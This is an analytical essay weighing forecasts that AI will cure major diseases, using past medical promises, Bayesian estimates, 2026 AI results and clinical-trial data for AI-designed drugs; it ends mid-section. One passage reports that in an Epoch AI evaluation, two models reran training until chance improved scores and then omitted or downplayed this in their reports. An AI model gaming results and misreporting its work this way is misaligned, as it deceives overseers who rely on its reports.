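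A STAT investigation, published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that Watson repeated the preferences of a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital. The doctors told Watson which treatment they would recommend for each kind of patient. It did not learn from whether patients lived or died. After nearly six years, it covered seven cancers.

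Nobody had shown that Watson helped patients. In most studies, researchers checked how often it agreed with local doctors. In Denmark it agreed with them about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Elsewhere agreement reached 96% for some cancers, but a system that agrees with doctors doesn't improve on their decisions. At Davos, Rometty had cited a more interesting test, though it measured Watson's suggestions rather than patients' survival. Watson found something extra in 30% of 1,000 cases that a panel of cancer specialists had also examined.

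The cancer centre MD Anderson spent $60 million on a related system before shelving it, and IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. In 2019, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, had rejected the usual verdict, telling reporters, "We never overpromised" (Lashinsky, 2019, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*).

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, has held up better than its reputation suggests. Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

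Part of Hinton's prediction came true on time. In January 2020 a Google team reported that its system had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms, and the FDA has since cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. But hospitals still need people to decide which scans a patient should have, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Any hospital that had taken Hinton's advice would now be short of staff. American training programmes offered a record number of places for new radiologists in 2025. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

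### The first AI drug companies

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia announced that a drug it had designed with AI was about to enter human trials, which it called a world first. The design work had taken about a year instead of the usual four or five. Exscientia's founder, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that AI might create all new drugs by the end of the decade.

The drug was for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Exscientia's Japanese partner dropped it after Phase I. It acted on the same brain receptor as the computer-discovered anxiety drug that had failed in 2006. AI had quickly found a new molecule for a target that chemists had worked on for decades. Exscientia raised several hundred million dollars on the stock market in 2021, and its competitor Recursion took it over in 2024. Hopkins's forecast has about three years left.

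BenevolentAI, based in London, had a more mixed record. In February 2020 its researchers used AI to search for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large randomised trials later showed that it reduced deaths, and the FDA fully approved it for hospital patients in 2022. Few AI companies have produced a comparable benefit, and BenevolentAI had not promised this one in advance. Investors valued the company at €1.5 billion in 2021, but its own eczema drug failed to relieve symptoms in a 2023 trial. It then cut about half its staff, and it left the stock exchange in 2025.

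### A promise that people kept

On 15 May 2020 the American government announced that Operation Warp Speed would deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. No vaccine existed yet, and many specialists thought the date unrealistic. The FDA authorised the first one on 11 December, so the hard part of the promise, a vaccine that worked, came on time. But the government had distributed only about 50 million doses by the end of January, and it reached 300 million about three months late.

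Of the eight promises in the table, seven have come due or had no deadline. Three failed outright, meaning the result fell far short and the promised method produced little. Three brought results that were later or smaller than promised, and one came true.

| Promise | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs designed by computer, 1981 | None | Several important drugs, the best known from the mid-1990s | Smaller |
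| Gene-based medicine, 2000–2001 | 2020 | Changed cancer treatment but hardly affected mental illness | Late and smaller |
| No suffering or death from cancer, 2003 | 2015 | Death rate down about 17% | Failed |
| Cancer "a solved problem", 2015 | 2026 | More than 600,000 American deaths a year | Failed |
| AI better than radiologists, 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Better at some tasks, while demand for radiologists grew | Smaller |
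| Watson and 80% of cancers, 2017 | End of 2017 | No proven benefit to patients, and IBM sold the business | Failed |
| AI might create all new drugs, 2020 | About 2030 | First drug dropped after Phase I | Not yet due |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | January 2021 | Vaccine on time, doses about three months late | Mostly kept |

All three promises that failed outright were about cancer, and each covered nearly the whole disease. The roadshow sentence has the same form but covers four groups of disease.

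### Which cases count as similar

A forecaster who can't judge a promise directly can ask how often similar promises came true. The set of similar cases is called a reference class. The best-known example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He and some colleagues guessed that the school textbook they were writing would take about two years, but it took eight. After making the guess, Kahneman asked one of them how long other such teams had needed. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had already known this when he made his own guess, which was as hopeful as everyone else's.

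Choosing a reference class for today's promises about AI is harder than it was for textbook projects, which resemble one another. Each choice favours a different side of the debate.

Sceptics would compare today's promises with earlier ones about computers and AI in medicine. Four of those have come due or had no deadline: computer-designed drugs, Watson, radiology and Fisher's forecast. None came true in full, though two produced something valuable. This record suggests a heavy discount, but the comparison groups a quiz-playing program with models that can now prove theorems.

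Another comparison is with promises to end a disease by a set date, whatever the technology. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a ten-year campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline. In 1988 the organisation's members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. They have cut cases by more than 99%, but the virus still circulates. In 2012 the American government adopted the goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025, and by then doctors had two drugs that slow it modestly. Counting the two cancer deadlines, none of the five promises was met on time, though the smallpox campaign came close.

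Amodei could reasonably object to both classes and compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. All three eventually changed most of the economy, which makes a large effect on medicine look very likely, but they took a long time. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, and American factories saw big productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Someone who chooses this class should be confident that AI will have a large effect but doubt a ten-year date, which is the position of Kapoor and his colleagues.

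The promises that people kept, or nearly kept, have more in common with each other than with any of these classes. In each case people had a method that seemed likely to work, a clear finish line and enough money. Smallpox vaccine was more than 150 years old when the eradication campaign began, scientists could already read DNA slowly when they promised to sequence the human genome, and researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years before COVID-19. Doctors have some of this for heart disease, since they know that lowering blood pressure and cholesterol prevents heart attacks, but they have much less for Alzheimer's. A forecaster should therefore start with a higher probability for heart disease, even though the roadshow video gives both the same deadline.

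Amodei's essay assumes powerful AI, which nobody has ever had, so there is no direct historical evidence of what would follow. We can only learn from history how people behave when they forecast the medical effects of a tool that impresses them.

### Objections to using the record

One objection is that people remember failures selectively. Watson became a famous flop partly because IBM advertised it so heavily, while a promise that comes true soon looks ordinary. Suppose 30 of every 100 promises come true, and that writers later recall one in five of those but three in five of the broken ones. They will recall 6 kept promises and 42 broken ones, so the success rate will look like

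6 / (6 + 42) = 12.5%,

less than half the true figure. The eight promises above have this defect, because their fame is one reason for choosing them.

Selection also works in the other direction, because companies publicise their successes and quietly drop failed projects. Bender told his audience in 2021 that this lets everyone declare victory while nobody knows what is really going on. The best protection is a list of predictions made before the results were known. Microsoft's 16 forecasts come close to that, and the one about curing disease did badly.

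Optimists also object that the earlier tools were weak, which is true of Watson and the computers of 1981. But this explains the genome case poorly, since the tool was excellent and the promised drugs still didn't arrive on time. It doesn't explain the failure of von Eschenbach's goal at all, since he was relying on the whole of cancer research. The people who made the earlier promises also thought their new tool was different from everything before it. Where the estimate for AI should start is a separate question from how much AI's recent achievements should change it.

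A more technical objection is that a handful of cases can't fix a rate. If each promise to end a disease had a 45% chance of success, the chance of five failures in a row would be

0.55⁵ = 0.05, or 5%.

Missing all five deadlines would be unlikely but possible if the true success rate were nearly one in two, so the misses alone can't rule out that rate. The uncertainty is even larger because the cases aren't independent. Two of the five concern cancer, and whatever made it hard in 2015 was probably still making it hard in 2026.

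### Money and other interests

The record gives only weak support for discounting Amodei's sentence further because he said it while selling shares, though many people do. Promises went badly for IBM, which was selling a product during a run of 21 quarters of falling revenue, and for Exscientia and BenevolentAI, which depended on investors. But sincere enthusiasm also seems to be enough to produce a bad date. Hinton had nothing to sell to hospitals and Fisher was answering an end-of-year questionnaire, and both missed their dates too. Von Eschenbach ran a public agency, although public agencies also have to ask legislators for money.

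Financial incentives may do more harm after a company makes a promise than when it makes one. IBM's managers left a warning from their own chief scientist out of the advertising. By September 2017, they had also run no clinical trial of Watson for Oncology, though hospitals were already using it. The venture capitalist Yoon Sup Choi suggested to STAT that a trial was too risky for the company because a weak result would have been very bad news. A forecaster can therefore learn more from whether a company lets outsiders test its claims than from whether it was raising money when it made them.

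Selling shares can even make companies word their written promises more carefully. American law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a first sale of shares to the public. That gives lawyers a reason to insist on words like "potentially", which appears in the letter from Anthropic's founders. Constantin reports that the same letter says AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and that Anthropic's work can cut the time for writing clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". A drug company can check the claim about reports within a week.

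Critics of these promises can also have a stake in the outcome. Booth argues that experienced drug-hunting teams remain essential, and his firm makes its money by backing them, though he has also invested in companies that design drugs by computer. Radiologists would rather hear that hospitals still need them. Szalay writes in *AI in drug discovery* that bringing AI straight to the bedside "has not worked well" but that AI is safer in the laboratory, where his own company uses it. A cancer surgeon, replying to Microsoft on his blog Respectful Insolence (2016), complained that newcomers often don't know which ideas specialists have already rejected. He was defending his own field, but he was right to doubt the forecast.

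Experts can also be too pessimistic. Early in the pandemic, Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, thought it was ridiculously optimistic to expect a COVID-19 vaccine within 12 to 18 months. The first one took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Critics rarely face consequences for being too pessimistic, since investors don't sue when a cure arrives sooner than expected.

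### A starting probability

The record can still supply a rough starting point: the chance that a promise to end a major disease within about ten years comes true in full and on time, before one considers how capable today's AI is. A simple formula combines the cases with whatever a person believed before seeing them:

probability = (k + a) / (n + a + b),

where k is the number of promises people kept out of n, and a and b are imaginary kept and broken promises that stand for the earlier belief. Someone with no opinion might add one of each. Someone who thinks that ending a disease in a decade is very hard might add one kept promise and 19 broken ones, which amounts to starting at 5%.

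| Past cases | No prior opinion | Sceptical prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Five promises to end a disease by a date, none kept | 14% | 4% |
| The same five plus the genome sequence and the COVID-19 vaccine, two kept | 33% | 11% |

The sceptical column is more reasonable, because almost nobody who knows medicine would give even odds that a major disease will end within ten years. The upper row also fits better, since neither sequencing DNA nor making a vaccine against a new virus is much like ending heart disease. The roadshow promise is larger than most of those in the table, which is a reason to go below 4%, but selective memory of failures is a reason to go above it. For each of the four diseases, a defensible range is about 2% to 10%, with 5% as a middle value. The chance of ending all four must be lower, perhaps 1%. It would be far lower if the four outcomes were independent, but an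 AI good enough to end one disease would probably help with the others.

These numbers are rough. A careful person who chose other cases or started from a different prior estimate could defend 1% or 15% for a single disease. One clear success would also change the estimate substantially. For example, if smallpox eradication had come ten months sooner, the 4% in the table would be 8%.

The starting probability for a weaker promise is much higher. Of the seven promises that have come due or had no deadline, four led to something substantial for patients or doctors, even if it was late or less than people had hoped. With no prior opinion, the formula gives a new promise of this kind a (4 + 1) / (7 + 2), or about 56%, chance of doing the same.

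## What AI's successes elsewhere say about medicine

AI's successes in 2026 should raise the starting probability of about 5% for ending one major disease within ten years. The size of the increase depends on how strongly success in mathematics, physics and programming correlates with success against disease.

### What AI did in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Mathematicians had long wondered whether they can, and the question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists it among several important open problems that AI agents had recently solved, in some cases when prompted by people with no formal training in mathematics.

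Researchers tested AI on theoretical physics by asking specialists for unpublished research problems with answers that nobody could guess. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and an expert from a neighbouring field much longer. The researchers gave 50 of these problems to five AI agents without any hints. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers had first marked several of its correct answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Without access to the web, the agent still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature.

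Software engineers saw similar gains. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

These results are a reason to doubt that today's AI will fail as Watson did, because Watson never did anything comparable, but none of them involved a living thing.

### Results closer to medicine

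AlphaFold, AI's most famous success in biology, has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI in medicine. It usually gives one shape for each protein, but a real protein's shape changes with its surroundings and with whatever is attached to it. When researchers compared predictions with experiments, they found errors in the details even where the model's confidence scores were high. Biologists therefore do best to treat a predicted structure as a very good hypothesis.

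Newer systems are more capable. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released free models that predict protein shapes and design new proteins. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed designs against five targets in cancer and immunology. In February Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind spin-off, had announced IsoDDE. The blog post *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* reports that IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time on a hard test of how drug-like molecules fit unfamiliar proteins, compared with about 23% for the latest AlphaFold. Its predictions of how tightly a molecule binds had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.78 for the best physics-based method.

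That is a real improvement, but a rough calculation shows how little of it might reach patients. Suppose that tight binding has a correlation of only 0.3 with benefit to patients, like the weak test in the earlier example. If a prediction tells a company about patients only by telling it about binding, the two correlations multiply. The better system then raises the correlation with patient benefit from

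0.78 × 0.3 = 0.23 to 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.26,

and even a perfect prediction of binding would raise it only to 0.3. Hassabis seems to agree that structure is not enough. The same post quotes him as saying that drug design will need "half a dozen more breakthroughs of that magnitude".

The most thorough test of a general AI model in this area is *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026. In the test, two versions of Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach firmly to a chosen target. Claude chose where on each target to attach, installed and ran other researchers' freely available specialised design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they bound, without knowing which model had designed each one or how Claude had ranked it.

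Of the 16 targets, 15 gave usable measurements, and Claude found binders for 14 of those. Altogether, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these results with the usual success rate in the field.

| Designs | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical protein-design projects | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
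| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per 24-hour session | 35.1% |
| Designs that Claude ranked first for their target | 49% |

The top row of the table is a loose comparison, because it comes from a public database of other people's designs, often for other targets. A better comparison involves a protein called RBX1, for which one of the two laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, had recently held an open design competition. Of the 245 competition entries, 9 bound to RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. Claude's best design also bound more than 11 times as tightly as the winning entry when the laboratory measured both together. But Claude had reports and results from Adaptyv's competitions to learn from.

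Claude had less help with all this than a junior scientist would get, but more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Its prompt was about 16,000 words long, roughly a third of it scientific guidance and the rest instructions for managing time, money and a team of AI sub-agents. Shanehsazzadeh revised the management instructions over several trial runs until Claude could work reliably for a day or two. Each 48-hour session had a computing budget of $50,000.

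Some of the failures are hard to explain. None of Claude's 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic says it isn't sure why. A company that can't predict which proteins its model will handle well should be cautious about predicting which diseases AI will help cure.

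The experiment is good evidence that AI can do weeks of skilled design work in two days. But the 15 targets can't be counted as 15 diseases or, as DeepTech points out, the 354 binders as 354 drugs. Anthropic itself calls a tightly binding molecule only the first step, and small proteins of this kind are not yet a standard type of medicine.

AI has also begun to take over some routine laboratory work besides the protein-making experiments at Ginkgo. In the same August post, Anthropic described giving Claude the raw instrument files for one chemical sample. Claude calculated in less than 25 minutes that the sample was 96.4% pure; the laboratory's own analysis gave 96.33%. The laboratory's finished report had taken four days, but its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements. Much of the time Claude saved was therefore time the sample had spent in a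 queue. Saving that time would still be valuable to a company that tests thousands of compounds.

Another case comes a little closer to patients because it tests where a drug goes in the body, which is one of the things a binding test leaves out. The company Manifold Bio simultaneously measures how millions of candidate binders spread through a living body, and it used Claude to choose the targets for its latest experiments, according to Anthropic.

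### Minutes for a proof, years for a drug

The main reason to doubt that these successes will carry over to cures is that feedback on cures is slow. Koller argues that AI improves fastest when it can try something and find out quickly, cheaply and accurately whether it worked. Programmers have compilers that reject faulty code within seconds, and some mathematicians now use programs that check every step of a proof. A drug must be judged by whether patients get better. Shaywitz, summarizing Koller's argument, writes that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster to show researchers sooner whether a drug worked.

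Anthropic similarly says in its August post that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check results fairly quickly. The table shows roughly how much that speed matters by giving the number of attempts an AI could make in ten years if it had to wait for each result before starting the next. The times are round guesses.

| What the AI is trying to do | Time per attempt | Attempts in ten years |
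|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem or fix a program | 10 minutes | About 526,000 |
| Design a protein that binds | 1 month | 120 |
| Show first evidence that a drug helps | 2 years | 5 |
| Prevent a slow disease | 5 years | 2 |

Even if an AI runs many attempts at once, it has to wait for each result before learning from it. Separate trials also compete for the same patients and doctors.

Quick checking also makes mistakes matter less. Suppose an AI has the right idea once in every 100 tries. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can let it try 100 times overnight and keep the proof that works. A drug company whose AI was right equally often would have to pay for about 100 trials in patients to find its drug. An AI that produces a brilliant proof may therefore be much less reliable than the proof suggests, because nobody needs to look at the failed attempts.

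This argument has a gap, however. Astra had no answer key while it was working on the physics problems, so it had to judge for itself when it had finished, and it was right even where the experts were wrong. An AI may learn to reason carefully on tasks people can check and then use that skill on tasks they can't. Anyone who expects this to happen on a large scale has good reason to expect more from AI in medicine than Koller does.

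But in a physics calculation the laws and starting conditions are known, so the answer already follows from them, whereas the answer to a question about a disease may depend on facts nobody has measured. AlphaFold had an unusually good starting point because biologists had spent decades working out protein structures by experiment. Proteins also fold in similar ways across distant species, so a structure from a bacterium can help predict one from a human. Shaywitz notes that neurodegenerative diseases don't carry over between species nearly as well.

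Astra got only one physics problem wrong, but that failure may be relevant to medicine. The agent had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which meant working backwards from an effect to its cause. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have slightly imprecise data and must work out what produced them. All five agents failed it. Finding the cause of Alzheimer's from measurements of patients' brains also requires working backwards. However, one question proves very little, and this one relied partly on a play on words in the prompt.

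### Research without an answer key

If slow feedback were the only obstacle, AI should already be good at research into AI itself, where an experiment takes hours, needs no patients and gives a numerical result. The research group Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking two leading models to invent a better way of training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

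On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% once Epoch accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. The model also seems to have copied existing techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but they still didn't fully match it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

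The two models' reports were also misleading. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report hardly mentioned the practice, and Sol's left it out. Epoch's researchers caught the problem because they could read the notes and check the numbers. In drug research, an exaggerated laboratory result could lead a company to start a trial that lasts for years.

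Epoch set a very high standard, though. It picked a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same computing time would probably not have matched it. It also tested only one invention. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

Other evidence is also mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but that real research is much broader. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on tasks from Epoch's daily work, such as planning research projects. An Epoch researcher had earlier tried to hand his own job over to AI, and it failed every task. The tasks differed, so the results don't measure a trend exactly, but they suggest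 AI is improving at work with no simple answer key.

Physicists describe a similar weakness in current AI agents. Chandra and colleagues say the agents are poor at dropping a problem that turns out to be too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find dull. The researchers are reporting their own experience and have no measurements to support it. The weakness matters for Amodei's virtual biologist, which would have to choose its own questions, because a poor choice in biology can waste years.

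### How far to raise the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these considerations. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true as if it is false. Here the claim is that one major disease will end within ten years, and the evidence is that AI reached its 2026 level of capability.

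The calculation uses odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If the evidence is four times as likely when the promise will come true as when it will fail, the new odds are

4 × 0.053 = 0.21,

and the new probability is

0.21 / (1 + 0.21) = 0.17, or 17%.

The answer depends heavily on the ratio used. The last column of this table shows what a person has to believe to choose each ratio.

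| Likelihood ratio | New probability | Chance that AI would be this good by now even if the disease will not end on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | At most 67% |
| 4 | 17% | At most 25% |
| 20 | 51% | At most 5% |

The limits in that column follow from the definition of the ratio. A ratio of 20 means that AI this good is 20 times as likely in a world where the disease will end on time as in a world where it won't. Since the first probability can't exceed 1, the second can't exceed one-twentieth. An optimist who chooses 20 must therefore think that AI would almost certainly not have been able to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 if the disease were still going to be common in 2036. A sceptic who chooses 1.5 thinks AI could easily have become that good anyway, because mathematics and medicine need such different things.

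The ratio also depends on what people expected before 2026. Someone could have reached 5% by assuming a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives soon and a 51% chance that it would then end the disease on time. If the results of 2026 convinced them that powerful AI is here, they should now say 51%. Someone else could have reached 5% by assuming a 68% chance of powerful AI and a 7% chance of success after that, and the same results should raise their estimate to 7% at most. The new results should therefore most affect people who doubted AI but thought biology would be easy for it, and should hardly move Koller, who never doubted that AI would become very capable.

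A ratio of about 4 is a reasonable middle choice. A ratio as low as 1.5 makes sense only for people who already thought AI this capable was quite likely to arrive by 2026, and few did. A ratio as high as 20 is hard to defend while AI is so much better at designing binders than at open-ended research. With a ratio of 4, someone who starts from 2% instead of 5% ends up at about 8%, and someone who starts from 10% ends up at about 31%.

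Applying the full ratio again for each new achievement would overstate the evidence, because an AI that can prove famous theorems was always likely to be good at calculations and code. The later results add much less than the first. Someone who multiplied by 4 for the proofs, again for the physics problems and again for the software would use a total ratio of 64 and arrive at 77%, which is too high. Disappointing results should count as well. If Epoch's findings are 0.8 times as likely in a world where the promise comes true as in one where it doesn't, they reduce the 17% to about 14%.

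### What people expect

Few people outside the AI companies seem to expect as much of AI as the people inside them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 91% of the company's own staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed had similar views of what AI can already do. So they disagree mainly about what it will be able to do in the future.

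Anthropic's staff use the strongest models every day, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they gain if the company succeeds, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to work there. An AI that can make a Nobel-level discovery would also still be a long way from producing a cure. The first CRISPR therapy won approval about eleven years after the discovery behind it. At that pace, a discovery made in 2030 would lead to an approved therapy in about 2041.

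In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the broader milestone of AI outperforming at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected it in 2047. If Amodei's 5 to 10 years started in 2050, they would end between 2055 and 2060. But his powerful AI wouldn't have to master every occupation, so it could arrive much sooner. The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes proof.

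Many people hope AI will cure diseases, though they may not expect it to. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, in another survey of public attitudes, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope.

Forecasts about particular drugs are harder to find, but drug companies' contracts give some idea of what they expect. Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic Labs $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion more if the work reaches agreed goals, according to *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*. Novartis paid $37.5 million and promised about $1.2 billion more on similar terms. In February 2025 Novartis doubled the number of drug projects in the partnership, so its scientists presumably liked what they had seen. Both companies still made nearly all of the money depend on later results, much as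 drug companies did in other AI deals at the time.

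## How AI-derived medicines have done in patients

AI has not yet produced an approved medicine by the usual definition, which covers drugs whose target or molecule a company chose or designed largely with AI. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, found none with full FDA approval as of October 2026. The definition excludes baricitinib, an arthritis pill that BenevolentAI's software identified as a possible COVID-19 treatment, because chemists had designed it years earlier without the software.

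### How many there are and how many pass

Neither the FDA nor the public trial registries record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so every total depends on who compiles it. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first serious attempt at a count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which studied companies built around AI. They counted 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1%. AI had found the target in only 24 cases.

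Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues updated the count in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). They found that 117 drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and only 8 Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). A drug can complete a phase without passing it, and the 117 include drugs for which AI only sped up part of an ordinary search.

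A looser tally by the industry tracker Medspark lists more than 173 programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. Much of that rise must come from differences in counting, because Jayatunga's group had already found 67 by early 2024.

The success rates come from different groups of companies. The last row shows the trade group's figures for all drugs between 2011 and 2020.

| Who was counted | Phase I success | Phase II success |
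|---|---|---|
| Companies built around AI, 2024 analysis | 80–90% | About 40%, from ten drugs |
| Small companies with verified use of AI, 2026 analysis | 75% | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| The whole industry, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% |

The middle row is from *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). IQVIA, which sells data and trial services to drug companies, checked each programme's use of AI rather than relying on the drug companies' own claims. That makes the comparison more trustworthy but leaves a fairly small group, with too few drugs in Phase III to analyse. Industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

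A high pass rate in Phase I is weak evidence that the drugs help anyone. Outside cancer, doctors usually give the drug to healthy volunteers for a short time, and a placebo would pass too. Jayatunga and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that AI is good at designing molecules with the properties a drug needs.

Another possible explanation is the choice of targets. Roland reports that the largest share of the AI programmes designed a new molecule for a target that was already known. In many such cases, other companies have already found out whether acting on the target is safe, which gives the newcomer an advantage unrelated to its software. AI also doesn't reliably predict harm. In August 2025 Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, stopped developing a cancer drug after the treatment killed two patients in Phase I.

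Phase II is the first stage where drugs have to show they work, and the 40% success rate for AI-derived drugs there comes from only ten drugs. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook saw 40% as an improvement on the industry's 29%. Jayatunga's group thought it was in line with historical averages. Ten drugs are too few to tell which view is right. Even if AI made no difference and every drug had a 29% chance of passing, four or more out of ten would pass about 32% of the time. Insilico Medicine, which has more reason than most to claim an advantage for AI, wrote in its 2025 trial report that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

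Even so, a better Phase I rate is worth something. If 75% of drugs pass Phase I and the later rates stay at the industry average, the share that reaches approval is

0.75 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.11, or 11%,

compared with 7.9% for all drugs. If the 40% in Phase II also turns out to be real, the share rises to 16%. Drug companies would be delighted with that, though five out of six of their drugs would still fail.

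Individual trials are more informative than averages over so few drugs. Of the four drugs below, only the melanoma vaccine is for a disease that Amodei named in the roadshow video.

### Rentosertib, designed by AI from the start

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI drug discovery because AI contributed both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice. Insilico's software searched biological data for targets and identified TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring. A second program then generated molecules to block it. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico's scientists report taking roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing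 a drug candidate. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the industry standard.

After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, doctors at 22 Chinese hospitals tested rentosertib in 71 patients. They randomly assigned the patients to one of three doses or a placebo, with about 18 people in each group, and followed them for 12 weeks. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, but most of what people quote from it is other results. The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 mL in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The smallest change that matters to a patient is about 80 mL.

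That is an encouraging result in a disease where doctors normally hope only to slow the decline. But 18 patients make for a very uncertain average. The 95% confidence interval for the high-dose group ran from 10.9 to 185.9 mL, or 87.5 mL either side of the average. The placebo group was about the same size, so its average was probably about as uncertain. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then

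√(87.5² + 87.5²) ≈ 124 mL.

The difference was 118.7 mL, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 240 mL. This rough calculation doesn't account for the fact that the trial tested three doses and the headline figure comes from the best one.

The patients also tolerated the drug less well than the trial report's phrase "safe and well tolerated" suggests. Only 67% of the high-dose group finished the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease that can itself affect the liver. Doctors would need to know whether the two drugs can be combined, because many patients already take nintedanib.

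Insilico gave the first patient a dose in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, its drug for pulmonary fibrosis, on 9 September 2026. It plans to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. If enrolment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment in about September 2028. An October 2026 review, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, says the drug could be a milestone for AI "if its efficacy is confirmed". For now it is a possible treatment, and nobody has suggested that it cures the disease.

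### Intismeran, a vaccine made for one patient

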